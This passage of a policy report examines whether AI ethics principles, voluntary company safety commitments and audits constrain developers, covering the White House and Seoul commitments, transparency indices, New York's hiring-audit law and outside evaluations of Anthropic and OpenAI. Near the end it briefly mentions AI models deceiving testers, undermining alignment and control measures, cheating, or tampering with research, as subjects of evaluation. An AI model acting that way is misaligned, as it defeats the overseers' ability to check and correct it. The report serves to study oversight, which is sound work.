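3. **Methods for applying principles.** Hospitals have well-tried ways to turn a principle into a decision about a particular patient. AI companies had few proven methods.
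4. **Accountability.** A doctor who behaves badly can lose the right to practise. AI developers don't need a licence, so nobody can take it away.

Mittelstadt concluded that agreement on broad principles can hide deep political and moral disagreement. According to the summary in *The State of AI Ethics Report (October 2020)*, principles become more abstract as their drafters try to accommodate more points of view, until everyone can agree on a word like "fair".

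These differences help explain why the premises fail. Without proven methods, developers can't settle design choices from the text. Without a duty to the people affected, or a profession that protects members who speak up, they have less authority to resist their employers and less to gain from trying. But two of the differences have narrowed since 2019. Developers now have more tools for testing fairness and explaining models, and the EU has a law on AI.

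The comparison also depends on the developers' field. Under China's 2026 guidance on medical imaging, ethics committees review research on AI systems, so people who develop these systems for hospitals already work within some of medicine's institutions, unlike developers of shopping recommendations.

*Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI* (2024) accepts that these differences may limit the influence of principles, but points out that principles can still be a starting point for discussing a particular system and can gradually change what a profession values. A gradual change would be hard to detect in an hour-long experiment, or in a survey of companies a year after a document came out. Mittelstadt's argument is compatible with such a change, since he claimed only that principles are not enough on their own.

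### Whether guidelines are useless

Munn (2022), in *The uselessness of AI ethics*, went further and argued that ethical principles are meaningless, because people dispute what they mean and cannot easily apply them. Munn also called them isolated, because the industry and the education system largely ignore ethics, and toothless, because breaking them has no consequences and they fit in with what companies want anyway. Munn concluded that the principles fail to reduce the harm AI does.

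One can accept many of these criticisms of particular guidelines and still reject the conclusion. On this view, guidelines are at an early stage and their faults can be fixed. Some newer ones already respond to the criticisms or include what Munn proposes as a replacement for guidelines. A vague text needs more detail, and developers who have never studied ethics need training, but neither fault shows that guidelines as such are a mistake.

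This defence works best against the charge that guidelines are meaningless. For example, the 2019 principles asked only for better reliability, whereas China's guidance on medical imaging names the measures that researchers should report. The defence is less convincing against the charge that guidelines are toothless, because a guideline with penalties would no longer be voluntary. The charge that guidelines are isolated has weakened as awareness has grown, at least in Europe and the United States.

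Required methods and adapted checklists have changed how some developers work, and the Australian principles made developers more aware of the issues, so "useless" is too strong. Munn could reply that none of this shows less harm to the public, which very little research has examined. The experiment by Cowgill and colleagues comes closest because it measured bias in finished programs, and the advice helped only a minority.

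The first premise therefore holds if knowing a principle means having heard of it, but many developers still don't know how to apply one. The second premise is false for broad principles but can be true for detailed guidance. Whether the third and fourth hold depends mostly on the employer. An engineer who believes in the EU guidelines but has no time to follow them will probably build much the same system as one who has never read them. If a manager requires a fairness test, the engineer will run it whatever she thinks of the guidelines.

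## Whether companies keep their voluntary commitments

A voluntary commitment is a promise by a named company to take stated measures that no law requires. Outsiders can check whether a company keeps such a promise more easily than whether it follows a general principle. A company that says "AI systems should be secure" has not said what it will do, to which systems or by when. If it promises to pay people who report flaws in its models, anyone can look for the payment scheme on its website.

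Many real commitments fall between these examples. In 2023 several companies promised the White House they would work on "protecting children", which could mean blocking abusive images or monitoring how young children use a chatbot.

### What would count as ethics washing

Whether a company keeps its promises does not prove or disprove ethics washing, the use of ethical statements to ward off regulation. A company that breaks a promise may have meant it and then run short of money or changed its mind. A company can also keep a promise that required little of it and then tell lawmakers that they have no need to act.

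The evidence therefore has to concern how a company uses its promise. The best evidence would be internal documents in which managers discuss a promise as a way to stop a bill. Lobbying records would also help, especially if a company opposes a law that would require what it has already promised. Such a law should change little for the company, so its opposition suggests that it isn't doing what it promised or wants to stay free to stop. But the company might also have honest objections to the paperwork or another part of the law.

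The public record is mixed. Under the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023), the companies intended their promises to last until regulation covering much the same issues came into force, so on paper the promises were not a substitute for law. But according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), public reassurances about safety from leaders at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI do not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. This mismatch is consistent with ethics washing, but it doesn't show why the companies made their promises. Researchers have mostly studied the simpler question of whether companies did what they promised.

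### The White House commitments

Seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple in July 2024. Among other things, they promised to test their models by trying to make them misbehave (red-teaming), to reward people who report flaws, to mark AI-generated sound and images, to publish their models' abilities and limits, and to guard against theft of the models' weights, which are most of a model's parameters and would let a thief run it.

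In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately scored each of the 16 companies on each question, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest. Vague wording in the commitments was a main cause of disagreement.

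The average score was 53%. OpenAI had the highest, with 83%, and Apple the lowest, with 13%. Every company reported what its models could do, which is also good advertising. None had done enough to help citizens understand the technology. The companies did worst on protecting model weights, where 11 of the 16 scored zero and the average was 17%. (The paper also gives this average as 22.9%, but only the lower figure fits the scores it describes.)

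A zero means that the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company did nothing. Only one of the eight commitments was to report to the public, and a company with excellent defences against theft has good reason not to describe them. The scores for weight security may therefore be too low.

Other scores are probably too high. The companies did best on marking AI-generated content, averaging 92%, partly because those that make no sound or images received the points automatically. The eight that do averaged 84%. Every company also got a point for joining an information-sharing forum because all belonged to a consortium run by a US government agency, but the researchers found no evidence that companies gave the government non-public information through it.

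The commitments also covered fewer models than they seemed to. In the September version, those that mention particular models apply only to models more powerful than the company's best model at the time. A company could release a slightly weaker model without testing it and not break its commitments. Wang and colleagues scored each company's flagship model, so some of the zeros may be for models the commitments did not cover.

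The White House created no way to monitor whether companies kept their commitments. Wang and colleagues at Brown, Harvard and Stanford recommend that companies publish a report of the actions they took on each point six months after making a commitment.

### The Seoul commitments

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies agreed to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Such a framework describes which dangerous abilities the company tests its models for, what level of risk it considers intolerable, and what it will do if a model approaches that level. Signatories also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below that level (quoted in *Frontier Safety Policies for AI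 Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2025).

These promises are easier to check than those made to the White House, because they include a document and a date. According to the law firm Freshfields' *Seoul summit sees further developments in international governance of frontier AI*, the companies also agreed to be open about how they carried out the promises. A lack of public evidence therefore counts more heavily against them.

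Twelve of the 20 companies had published a framework by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. In METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the companies without one include Mistral of France, Inflection of the United States, and three Chinese companies, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu. IBM had summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had written a framework for AI that runs on its devices, but METR counts neither. Mistral and Zhipu, which is now called Z.ai, still had no framework in June 2026.

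The count is lower if a framework has to contain what the companies promised. METR found that nine of the 12 frameworks set thresholds for dangerous abilities, nine gave conditions for halting a release, and eight gave conditions for halting development. Only the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 had all three, so on this stricter reading six of the 20 signatories had kept the promise ten months after the deadline. This reading may be slightly too strict, since a company could define intolerable risk without a threshold for abilities.

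In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), from the nonprofit SaferAI, graded the quality of the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria, drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They gave low scores, but accept that this may be natural in a field so much younger than aviation. They are more concerned that the wording is often too vague for anyone to tell whether a company has kept to its framework. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) also reports that it is uncertain whether companies follow their frameworks, and recommends that they have outsiders check.

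Companies can also rewrite their frameworks. The Future of Life Institute reports that by mid-2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own when a model approached a danger line. Some had made a pause depend on what competitors did. The promise not to develop or deploy such a model, as quoted, has no exception for competition. A company could argue that pausing alone would only hand the lead to less careful rivals. That is a serious argument, but companies could have made it in May 2024 too. All four have kept their promise to publish a framework, but they have retreated from the most demanding part of what they promised.

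Evidence on whether companies carry out their frameworks comes partly from the companies themselves. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Frontier AI Safety Commitments AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2025) listed xAI's framework as "substantially implemented", apparently based on xAI's own account. The next edition listed implementation as only "in progress", but xAI did not answer the institute's questionnaire for that edition, so its practices may not have changed.

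### What companies report about themselves

The G7 countries asked the OECD to design a way to monitor who follows the code of conduct based on the Hiroshima principles. In February 2025, the OECD launched a voluntary questionnaire on topics such as risk assessment, security and incident handling. It publishes the answers online so that companies can learn from one another, as the Canadian government explains in ISED's *Toolkit for small- and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs) deploying artificial intelligence (AI)*.

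Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind submitted substantial reports. Meta, xAI and Mistral, which are also based in G7 countries, submitted none. In September 2025 the OECD published an analysis of the reports it had received. The Future of Life Institute calls it one of the first comparisons of how AI companies manage risk. The analysis relies on the companies' own accounts, so it can show that one company describes its testing in more detail than another, but not that either did the tests. It also leaves out companies that submitted no report, which may well have the weakest practices.

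*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) at Stanford, Berkeley, Princeton and MIT, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of openness, from the sources of their training data to the effects of their products. The average score was about 41, up from 37 in 2023 but down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generator company Midjourney each scored 14. Companies were most secretive about training data, computing power, and how people use their models.

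The fall since 2024 is partly a result of new indicators and a different group of companies, but some companies did become more secretive. AI21 Labs, an Israeli company, disclosed in 2024 how much energy it had used to train its model, but not in 2025. Scores also depend on how much effort companies put into reporting. Six companies, including Anthropic, Alibaba and DeepSeek, did not submit a report, so the researchers had to collect the information themselves. Companies that wrote their own reports scored considerably higher.

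A company can also be open without keeping its safety promises. IBM had the highest score in the index's history, but it had not published a framework that METR would count under the Seoul commitments, and it scored zero on protecting model weights in the White House study.

Kevin Klyman and Rishi Bommasani worked on both the transparency index and the White House study, so the two sources are not fully independent. Klyman took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had finalised the index's scores, and had no further part in the project.

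### Promises by Chinese companies

The August 2019 industry convention that Long and colleagues list was a self-discipline pledge by China's AI Industry Alliance. Its five headings are more like principles than promises, and they give an outsider little to check.

The China AI Industry Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* (2024) are more specific. The first 17 signatories joined in December 2024 and included Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent, DeepSeek and Zhipu. They promised to put a named leader in charge of AI safety, set up specialist teams, have experts attack their models before release, protect training data, disclose their safety measures, and study the risks of agents and robots.

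The Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, finds strong similarities between the Chinese text and the Seoul commitments, whose creators had approached Chinese companies before the summit. But the Chinese text lacks the most demanding part of the Seoul commitments. Companies promise to define "realistic safety risk baselines", but they do not promise to publish them or to hold back a model that exceeds them. The text also has no deadline.

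The China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a think tank under the industry ministry, drafted these commitments. In *人工智能安全治理蓝皮书* (2026), CAICT states that 22 companies had signed them and that 18 companies disclosed in July 2025 how they were carrying them out. That compares well with the 12 of 20 companies that had published a framework under the Seoul commitments, but the Chinese companies had promised less and were reporting on their own work.

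The report does give some examples of action that fits the first commitment. Alibaba and Tencent have set up bodies to govern AI safety, and China Mobile has issued internal guidance on AI risks. But the acknowledgements list all three companies as having helped with the report, and the report gives no dates to show whether they acted before or after signing.

CAICT also tests models, and found that language models made things up in more than 10% of their outputs, while models that also handle images or sound did so in more than 30%. *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*, from ChinAI, a newsletter on Chinese AI, reports that these tests have revealed high risks but that CAICT anonymises most of the results, so readers often cannot tell which signatory made a faulty model.

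In July 2025 CAICT led work on an expanded version of the commitments. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that it puts slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and the risks of advanced AI, and that DeepSeek was conspicuously absent. A reader objected in a comment there that the new version was a plan for future work, which companies had not yet signed, and that DeepSeek had just disclosed its measures under the old one. The English text that ITHome published reads more like a promise than a plan, since in it members of a new national association "solemnly launch" the commitments. Even so, a missing signature is weak evidence of how DeepSeek tests its models.

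Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety group, publishes independent tests of models. Its newsletter, *AI Safety in China*, reported in May 2026 that safeguards against misuse were improving but safety against loss of control had stagnated. In August it reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold as several models crossed a key threshold. These tests measure how risky models are, not whether companies keep their promises. Chinese companies have not promised to hold back riskier models, so a company could keep all its commitments and still release one.

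### Grading American, European and Chinese companies together

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology, covers all three regions in its index. For the July 2026 edition, it collected evidence, mostly from public documents, on 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts then graded the companies on a scale from F (0) to A (4).

| Company | Seoul framework | Hiroshima report | Overall grade |
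|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Published | Yes | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | Published | Yes | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | Published | Yes | C (2.01) |
| Meta | Published | No | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai | Promised, not published | No | D- (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | Did not sign | No | D- (0.87) |
| xAI | Published | No | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | Did not sign | No | F (0.47) |
| Mistral | Promised, not published | No | F (0.33) |

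xAI published a framework and still did worse than Alibaba, which had not promised one. The experts saw no procedure at xAI that connected its thresholds to decisions about releasing models.

The grades depend heavily on judgement. Each expert decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps individual grades confidential, so outsiders cannot see how much the experts disagreed. Some indicators have little to do with how safely a company works. One is whether the company answered the institute's questionnaire, which Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. Another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is scientific consensus that it would be safe. A careful company might disagree with that call.

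The institute tried to be fair to Chinese companies. Its experts included Yi Zeng, the lead drafter of the Beijing principles, and it gave all of them a summary of Chinese regulation so that they would not judge every company by American and European habits. But the indicators for voluntary cooperation cover the Seoul commitments, the Hiroshima reports and a European code of practice, and omit the Chinese commitments of 2024, which Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai had all signed. Giving the companies credit for signing would probably not have changed their grades much, since the experts' main criticism was that none of the three had published a full safety framework.

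### Why a company keeps a promise

When a company does what it promised, it may be because of the promise, or because the company had already planned the measure, expected a law to require it, or had customers who asked for it.

Some companies had made plans before they signed. *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024) dates Anthropic's framework to September 2023 and OpenAI's to December 2023, so in Seoul both companies promised something they had largely done. In the White House study, the first seven signatories averaged 69% and the eight that joined in September averaged 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments fitted the first group's existing practices better. They also searched for evidence dating back to the beginning of 2023, so a measure a company took in March could count towards a promise it made in July.

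Evidence supports the other explanations too. The Future of Life Institute notes that five companies published or updated fuller frameworks as deadlines approached in American and European laws that require such frameworks. IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, the three most open companies in the transparency index, sell mainly to businesses, which may want this information before they buy.

The timing of the Seoul frameworks is the best evidence that a promise itself had an effect. Four companies had published one by September 2024 and 12 by May 2025, and the deadline fell between those dates. But the EU was drafting its code of practice during the same months, and companies may have been preparing for that. Among the Chinese companies in the safety index, signing made no visible difference. Z.ai promised a framework in Seoul, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not, and none of the three published one.

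Outside scoring can also change what companies do. When the transparency index first asked companies to submit reports, in 2024, they disclosed new information on an average of about 17 of the 100 indicators. The index almost certainly prompted these disclosures, since the companies made them in reports written for it. However, publishing information is much easier for a company than delaying a product.

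To separate these causes, researchers would have to compare companies that made a promise with similar companies that did not, before and after the promise. Suppose ten companies promise to reward people who report flaws, and over two years the number with a reward scheme rises from four to eight. If the number rises from three to six among ten similar companies that made no such promise, the promise seems to account for only one of the four new schemes. Even that one is doubtful, because a company that already plans a scheme is more likely to make the promise.

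A government could test whether signing commitments changes what companies do by inviting a few hundred smaller AI companies to sign, a randomly chosen half now and the rest in two years. Both halves would face the same laws and have similar customers, and about the same number of companies in each would already have planned to adopt the promised measures. If the first half adopted more of those measures during the two years, the invitation to sign would be the likely cause.

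Such an experiment would not work with the companies that build the most advanced models, because there are too few of them. To study these companies, researchers would need budgets and hiring plans from before the signing, which would show what each company already intended to do. They could then compare the measures a company promised with measures it had not promised but that the same laws and customers required. If the company took the promised measures sooner, the promise probably made a difference.

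## Whether a system can be audited against a principle

Most of the researchers who scored companies' promises saw only what the companies published or chose to tell them. Auditors can ask for more, because they examine a system and its records against a stated criterion. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) models AI audits on financial ones, in which accountants check a company's books against published rules and give an opinion that investors can use. Such an audit needs four things:

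1. **A criterion that a system can fail.** Nobody can show that a loan model breaks the rule "be fair". Anyone with the figures can show that it breaks the rule "approve women at least 80% as often as men".
2. **Access to evidence.** The auditor needs the applications and the decisions, and sometimes the model itself.
3. **An examiner independent of the maker.** An auditor who would lose money or a job by reporting a failure has a reason not to find one.
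4. **A consequence.** Someone has to act on a bad result, for example a regulator who imposes a fine or a board that withdraws the model.

### Auditability in the two texts

The EU guidelines and the Chinese principles both include auditability. According to the European Commission's summary, auditability "enables the assessment of algorithms, data and design processes" and matters most in critical applications. The full guidelines refer to both internal and external auditors, and state that independent auditors should be able to examine systems that affect fundamental rights. They don't specify who appoints the auditor or what happens after a bad report. The Chinese committee named no auditor, and in DigiChina's translation it asked only that systems "gradually achieve" auditability.

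| Need | EU guidelines | Chinese principles |
|---|---|---|
| **Criterion** | Seven requirements and a list of questions, with no pass mark | Eight properties, to improve continuously or achieve gradually |
| **Access** | Records of data, algorithms and decisions, though trade secrets may stay confidential | Traceability, achieved gradually |
| **Examiner** | Internal or external auditors, with independent audits possible where fundamental rights are at stake | Nobody in particular, though "supervisability" implies a supervisor |
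| **Consequence** | Redress for people harmed; work stops where no acceptable trade-off exists | An "accountability mechanism" that someone still has to establish |

Both texts help most with access, because traceability gives an auditor records to examine. But a system can be auditable without anyone auditing it. For example, a bank could keep perfect records of every loan decision and never show them to an outsider.

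### How the assessment list works

The European experts came closest to a criterion in their assessment list. The 2019 pilot had more than 350 participants, according to the European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The High-Level Expert Group on AI's *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* reports that, as a result of the pilot, the experts shortened the list, removed overlapping questions, separated legal duties from recommendations, and cut ambiguous adjectives. They also let users skip questions that earlier answers had made irrelevant.

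A bank could use the final version on its loan model as follows:

1. The bank gathers a team that includes engineers, lawyers and staff who deal with applicants. The team can leave out questions that don't suit banking and add its own.
2. The team answers the questions under each requirement. Under robustness, it considers whether low accuracy could have damaging consequences and whether the bank monitors accuracy. Under fairness, it states whether it considered other definitions of fairness before choosing one. Under accountability, it states whether independent third parties can audit the system.
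3. The web version turns the answers into a chart covering the seven requirements and a list of recommendations.
4. The bank decides what to do. If it answered that no outsider could audit the model, it might start keeping better logs, or it might do nothing.

The question about fairness could be useful, because an engineer who has to answer it will at least learn that equal approval rates and equal opportunity are different measures. But the bank can truthfully answer "yes" whichever measure it chose, and even if its model does badly on both.

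*The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham, 2023) describes the list as a tool that organisations use to assess both their systems and the governance around them. A bank with an ordinary model and a good complaints process should therefore get credit for the process.

### Trials of the list and the guidelines

In *Exploring the Assessment List for Trustworthy AI in the Context of Advanced Driver-Assistance Systems* (2021), Markus Borg and colleagues tried the list on a driver-assistance system they were developing that used machine learning. Most of the list applied, but they found that they could disregard some questions on human agency and transparency. They also concluded that a supplier alone could not answer the larger questions about society and the environment, since it makes only one part of a car. They asked for less repetitive versions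 of the list, adapted to particular industries and to stages of a system's life.

The developers used the list to plan their work, and it seems to have worked well for that. The trial is poor evidence that the list can identify a bad system, because the people who answered the questions had also built the product and wanted to follow the guidelines.

Roberto Zicari and colleagues came closer to an audit in *On Assessing Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, also from 2021. They assessed a system in Copenhagen that listens to emergency calls and warns the dispatcher when a caller seems to be describing a cardiac arrest. Outside specialists in medicine, law, ethics and computing worked with the emergency service, using the EU guidelines rather than the later list as their framework. They said the system might work less well for callers whose first language was not Danish, and dispatchers might be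 ignoring warnings they could not understand. A randomised trial had already found that the warnings did not significantly improve dispatchers' recognition of cardiac arrests.

The outside specialists who carried out this assessment had good access to the system. They found problems that a questionnaire might have missed, partly because they discussed how people would use the system in an emergency. But the guidelines set no numerical limit on how much worse the system could perform for speakers of other languages. The specialists could describe the concern and recommend changes, but the emergency service decided whether to make them.

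Critics usually object that organisations score themselves on the assessment list and that it has no thresholds. These two faults make each other worse. Suppose one bank tests its model on every group of customers and reports the ten problems it finds, while another tests very little and finds none. The second bank looks better on paper, and because the list requires neither an outside examiner nor a minimum amount of testing, nobody would find out why. The experts could reply that they designed the list to help organisations learn about their risks, not to rank organisations. This is a good answer as long as nobody treats a completed list as proof that a system is trustworthy.

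### Certificates in China and from ISO

Chinese institutions went beyond self-assessment to third-party testing. According to an OECD catalogue entry on the Ministry of Science and Technology's 2019 principles, CAICT, the think tank that drafted the Chinese companies' safety commitments, works with the AI Industry Alliance to test and certify AI systems. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment reported in early 2022 that the first certificates for "trustworthy AI" had gone to facial recognition systems.

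A certificate is more useful than a questionnaire if the tester can refuse to grant it. It can also affect sales, since a hospital or city government might buy only certified products. It is less clear that the tester is independent, because the alliance is a government-sponsored industry body and represents the industry that wants the certificates. Its sponsors might want strict tests, because a scandal would embarrass them, or easy ones, because they want the industry to grow.

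A test result also covers only what the tester measured. Engineers can check whether a facial recognition system confuses two faces, or accepts a photograph held up to the camera, but not whether the police should use it at a demonstration. China has separate ethics review committees for some questions of that kind.

The international standard ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, applies to organisations rather than products. A company that follows it sets an AI policy, assesses the risks and effects of its systems, assigns responsibilities, keeps records and reviews its own performance. An outside certification body can audit the company, require it to correct failures, and withhold or withdraw the certificate.

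All four needs are met here, but the criterion concerns management. Suppose the bank's policy is to check approval rates by sex every quarter. An auditor can ask for the last four checks and find that the bank did only three, which is a clear failure. If the bank did all four, recorded that women got far fewer loans, discussed the difference and decided it was acceptable, it may well keep its certificate. Applicants would benefit somewhat from the bank knowing what its model does, but the model would not necessarily be fairer.

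### When New York made audits compulsory

New York City's Local Law 144 covers software that helps employers decide whom to hire or promote. Employers that use it must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish a summary and tell applicants about the software. The city enacted the law in 2021 and began to enforce it on 5 July 2023. Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection* calls it one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithmic systems for bias.

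The main measure in these audits is the impact ratio. Suppose the software recommends 50 of 100 men for interview and 35 of 100 women. The impact ratio for women is their selection rate divided by the men's, 35% over 50%, or 0.7. American regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign of discrimination. But the New York law sets no minimum, so the employer can publish a ratio of 0.7 and keep using the software without breaking that law, although an applicant might still sue under older laws against discrimination.

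According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), the city's rules also don't settle how auditors get access to an algorithm, what evidence they collect or how they interpret it. Employers can exclude some of their past data, such as a particular period, if they disclose the choice, so an employer could leave out the year in which its software performed worst.

Auditors also ran into practical difficulties. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) reviewed audits made under the law while developing software to help employers comply. They said that the reliability of the data, the choice of groups to include and the impact ratio itself needed attention, among other things. Both work for Eticas, an auditing company, so they have an interest in more and better audits, but they also know the work first-hand.

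The larger problem was that few employers published anything. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues had 155 student investigators check the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18, or just under 5%, and notices to applicants from 13. The other 373 did not necessarily break the law, because many may have used no such software. The law also covers software only if it plays a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge that for themselves. An employer could decide that the law does not apply because its recruiters make the final choice, and publish nothing. An outsider who finds nothing published cannot tell whether the employer broke the law or was not covered by it, which is why the researchers called the result "null compliance".

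Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The software may have been that even-handed. Employers with worse figures may also have stopped using it, or found reasons to think that the law did not cover them. The published audits are consistent with all of these explanations, so they reveal little about hiring software in general.

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a report on how well the city enforced the law. The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance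 reviews and the handling of complaints.

Enforcement that depends on complaints is especially weak here. An applicant who doesn't know that software rejected her has no reason to complain, and an employer that ignores the law will not have told her. The Comptroller's 13 recommendations push the department towards looking for violations itself.

New York therefore required an independent examiner and a number, but set no threshold for that number. The city could impose fines of up to $1,500 for a violation, but it seldom found violations. The EU guidelines and the Chinese principles would face the same difficulty if a government made auditability compulsory without deciding which companies have to prove their systems are auditable and who looks for those that don't.

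### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Auditing the most advanced AI models is harder than calculating the ratio of two selection rates. Anthropic publishes risk reports in which it argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and METR, a nonprofit evaluator, reviews parts of them. In a review of the February 2026 report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion about the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR then published an updated review in which it anticipated that Anthropic would revise its argument in the public report, a modest consequence of METR's review.

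The August report claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in Anthropic's models was low as of July 2026. A misaligned model pursues aims that its developers did not intend. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that their best guess was also that the risk was low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

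The two halves of METR's verdict are compatible. METR can be reassured about Anthropic's models because their capabilities are limited, and still find Anthropic's evidence too weak to show that they are safe. That reassurance will no longer hold as the models become more capable, unless Anthropic finds better evidence.

The October review met the four needs only in part:

- **Criterion.** METR could reject the claim that risk was low, but it had no agreed measure of misalignment to apply.
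- **Access.** The reviewers relied entirely on Anthropic's internal report and described their work as relatively lightweight. The internal version still made a difference, because examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.
- **Independence.** METR wrote the review, but Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions.
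- **Consequence.** The review put criticism on the public record. It gave METR no power to delay or withdraw a model.

METR had much better access for its next reviews, published on 5 November. Anthropic gave it a private version of the risk report and extensive other data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold for this kind of risk. That threshold was closer to a criterion that a system could fail, and METR was less sure than Anthropic that the models had passed.

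METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examines how far AI speeds up Anthropic's own research, but the public could not check most of its reasoning. METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster, and that risk is real. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to describe what kinds of evidence were missing. Readers therefore have to trust METR instead of Anthropic, which is an improvement only if METR is competent and independent.

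### Evaluators inside the companies

On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it wants outsiders to see the evidence and publish reasoned conclusions. It says evaluators need expertise in testing advanced models and should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees received company equipment and a workspace. That article and Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) both report that Anthropic can require the evaluators to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports.

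OpenAI followed a month later. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Two of them have described their terms in detail, in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*:

| | Apollo Research | Transluce |
|---|---|---|
| **Length** | Four months, with a team of six | Six weeks from early December 2026 |
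| **Subject** | Whether models try to undermine the measures that keep them aligned and under control | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception, manipulation and cheating |
| **Access** | Training, evaluations and use inside OpenAI, within agreed limits | A handful of models with their unedited reasoning, selected tests, and records of earlier runs |
| **Publication** | Can explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work | OpenAI can request redactions; no results about models that only OpenAI uses |

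Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, which removes one common reason to doubt an auditor. But OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce will publish a record of what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. It can also complain to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings. That committee is probably the closest the arrangement comes to enforcement, because it can act on findings the public never sees.

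The ban on publishing results about internal models matters because companies often use their newest models internally for some time before releasing them, and an unreleased model can still break into other systems or tamper with research. If Transluce found that such a model deceived its testers while every released model behaved well, its public report could include only the results for the released models.

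Critics also think that OpenAI promised more than it delivered. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, offered evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its access is not comparable to that. Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. Employees can point out what an evaluator has failed to ask about. But if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo has to inform OpenAI before any substantial conversation, so an employee with a serious complaint may well stay quiet.

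OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of evaluation, that it expects to deepen the relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to other employees. These are pilots, so it is too early to judge them by their results. But EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that the limits might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users or whether safeguards would detect such actions.

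Companies want to keep their models secret, and evaluators want to keep their test questions secret because a company that sees them in advance can train its model to answer them. MINT's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes tests that use secure computation to protect both. Three Google DeepMind researchers wrote of one such arrangement that "Google cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". The method suits questions with fixed answers, but it would not help an evaluator who needs to interview staff or find out why they ignored a warning. MINT also describes a framework from the auditing organisation AVERI that defines four levels of assurance, which could help readers tell a brief outside test from a deep investigation.

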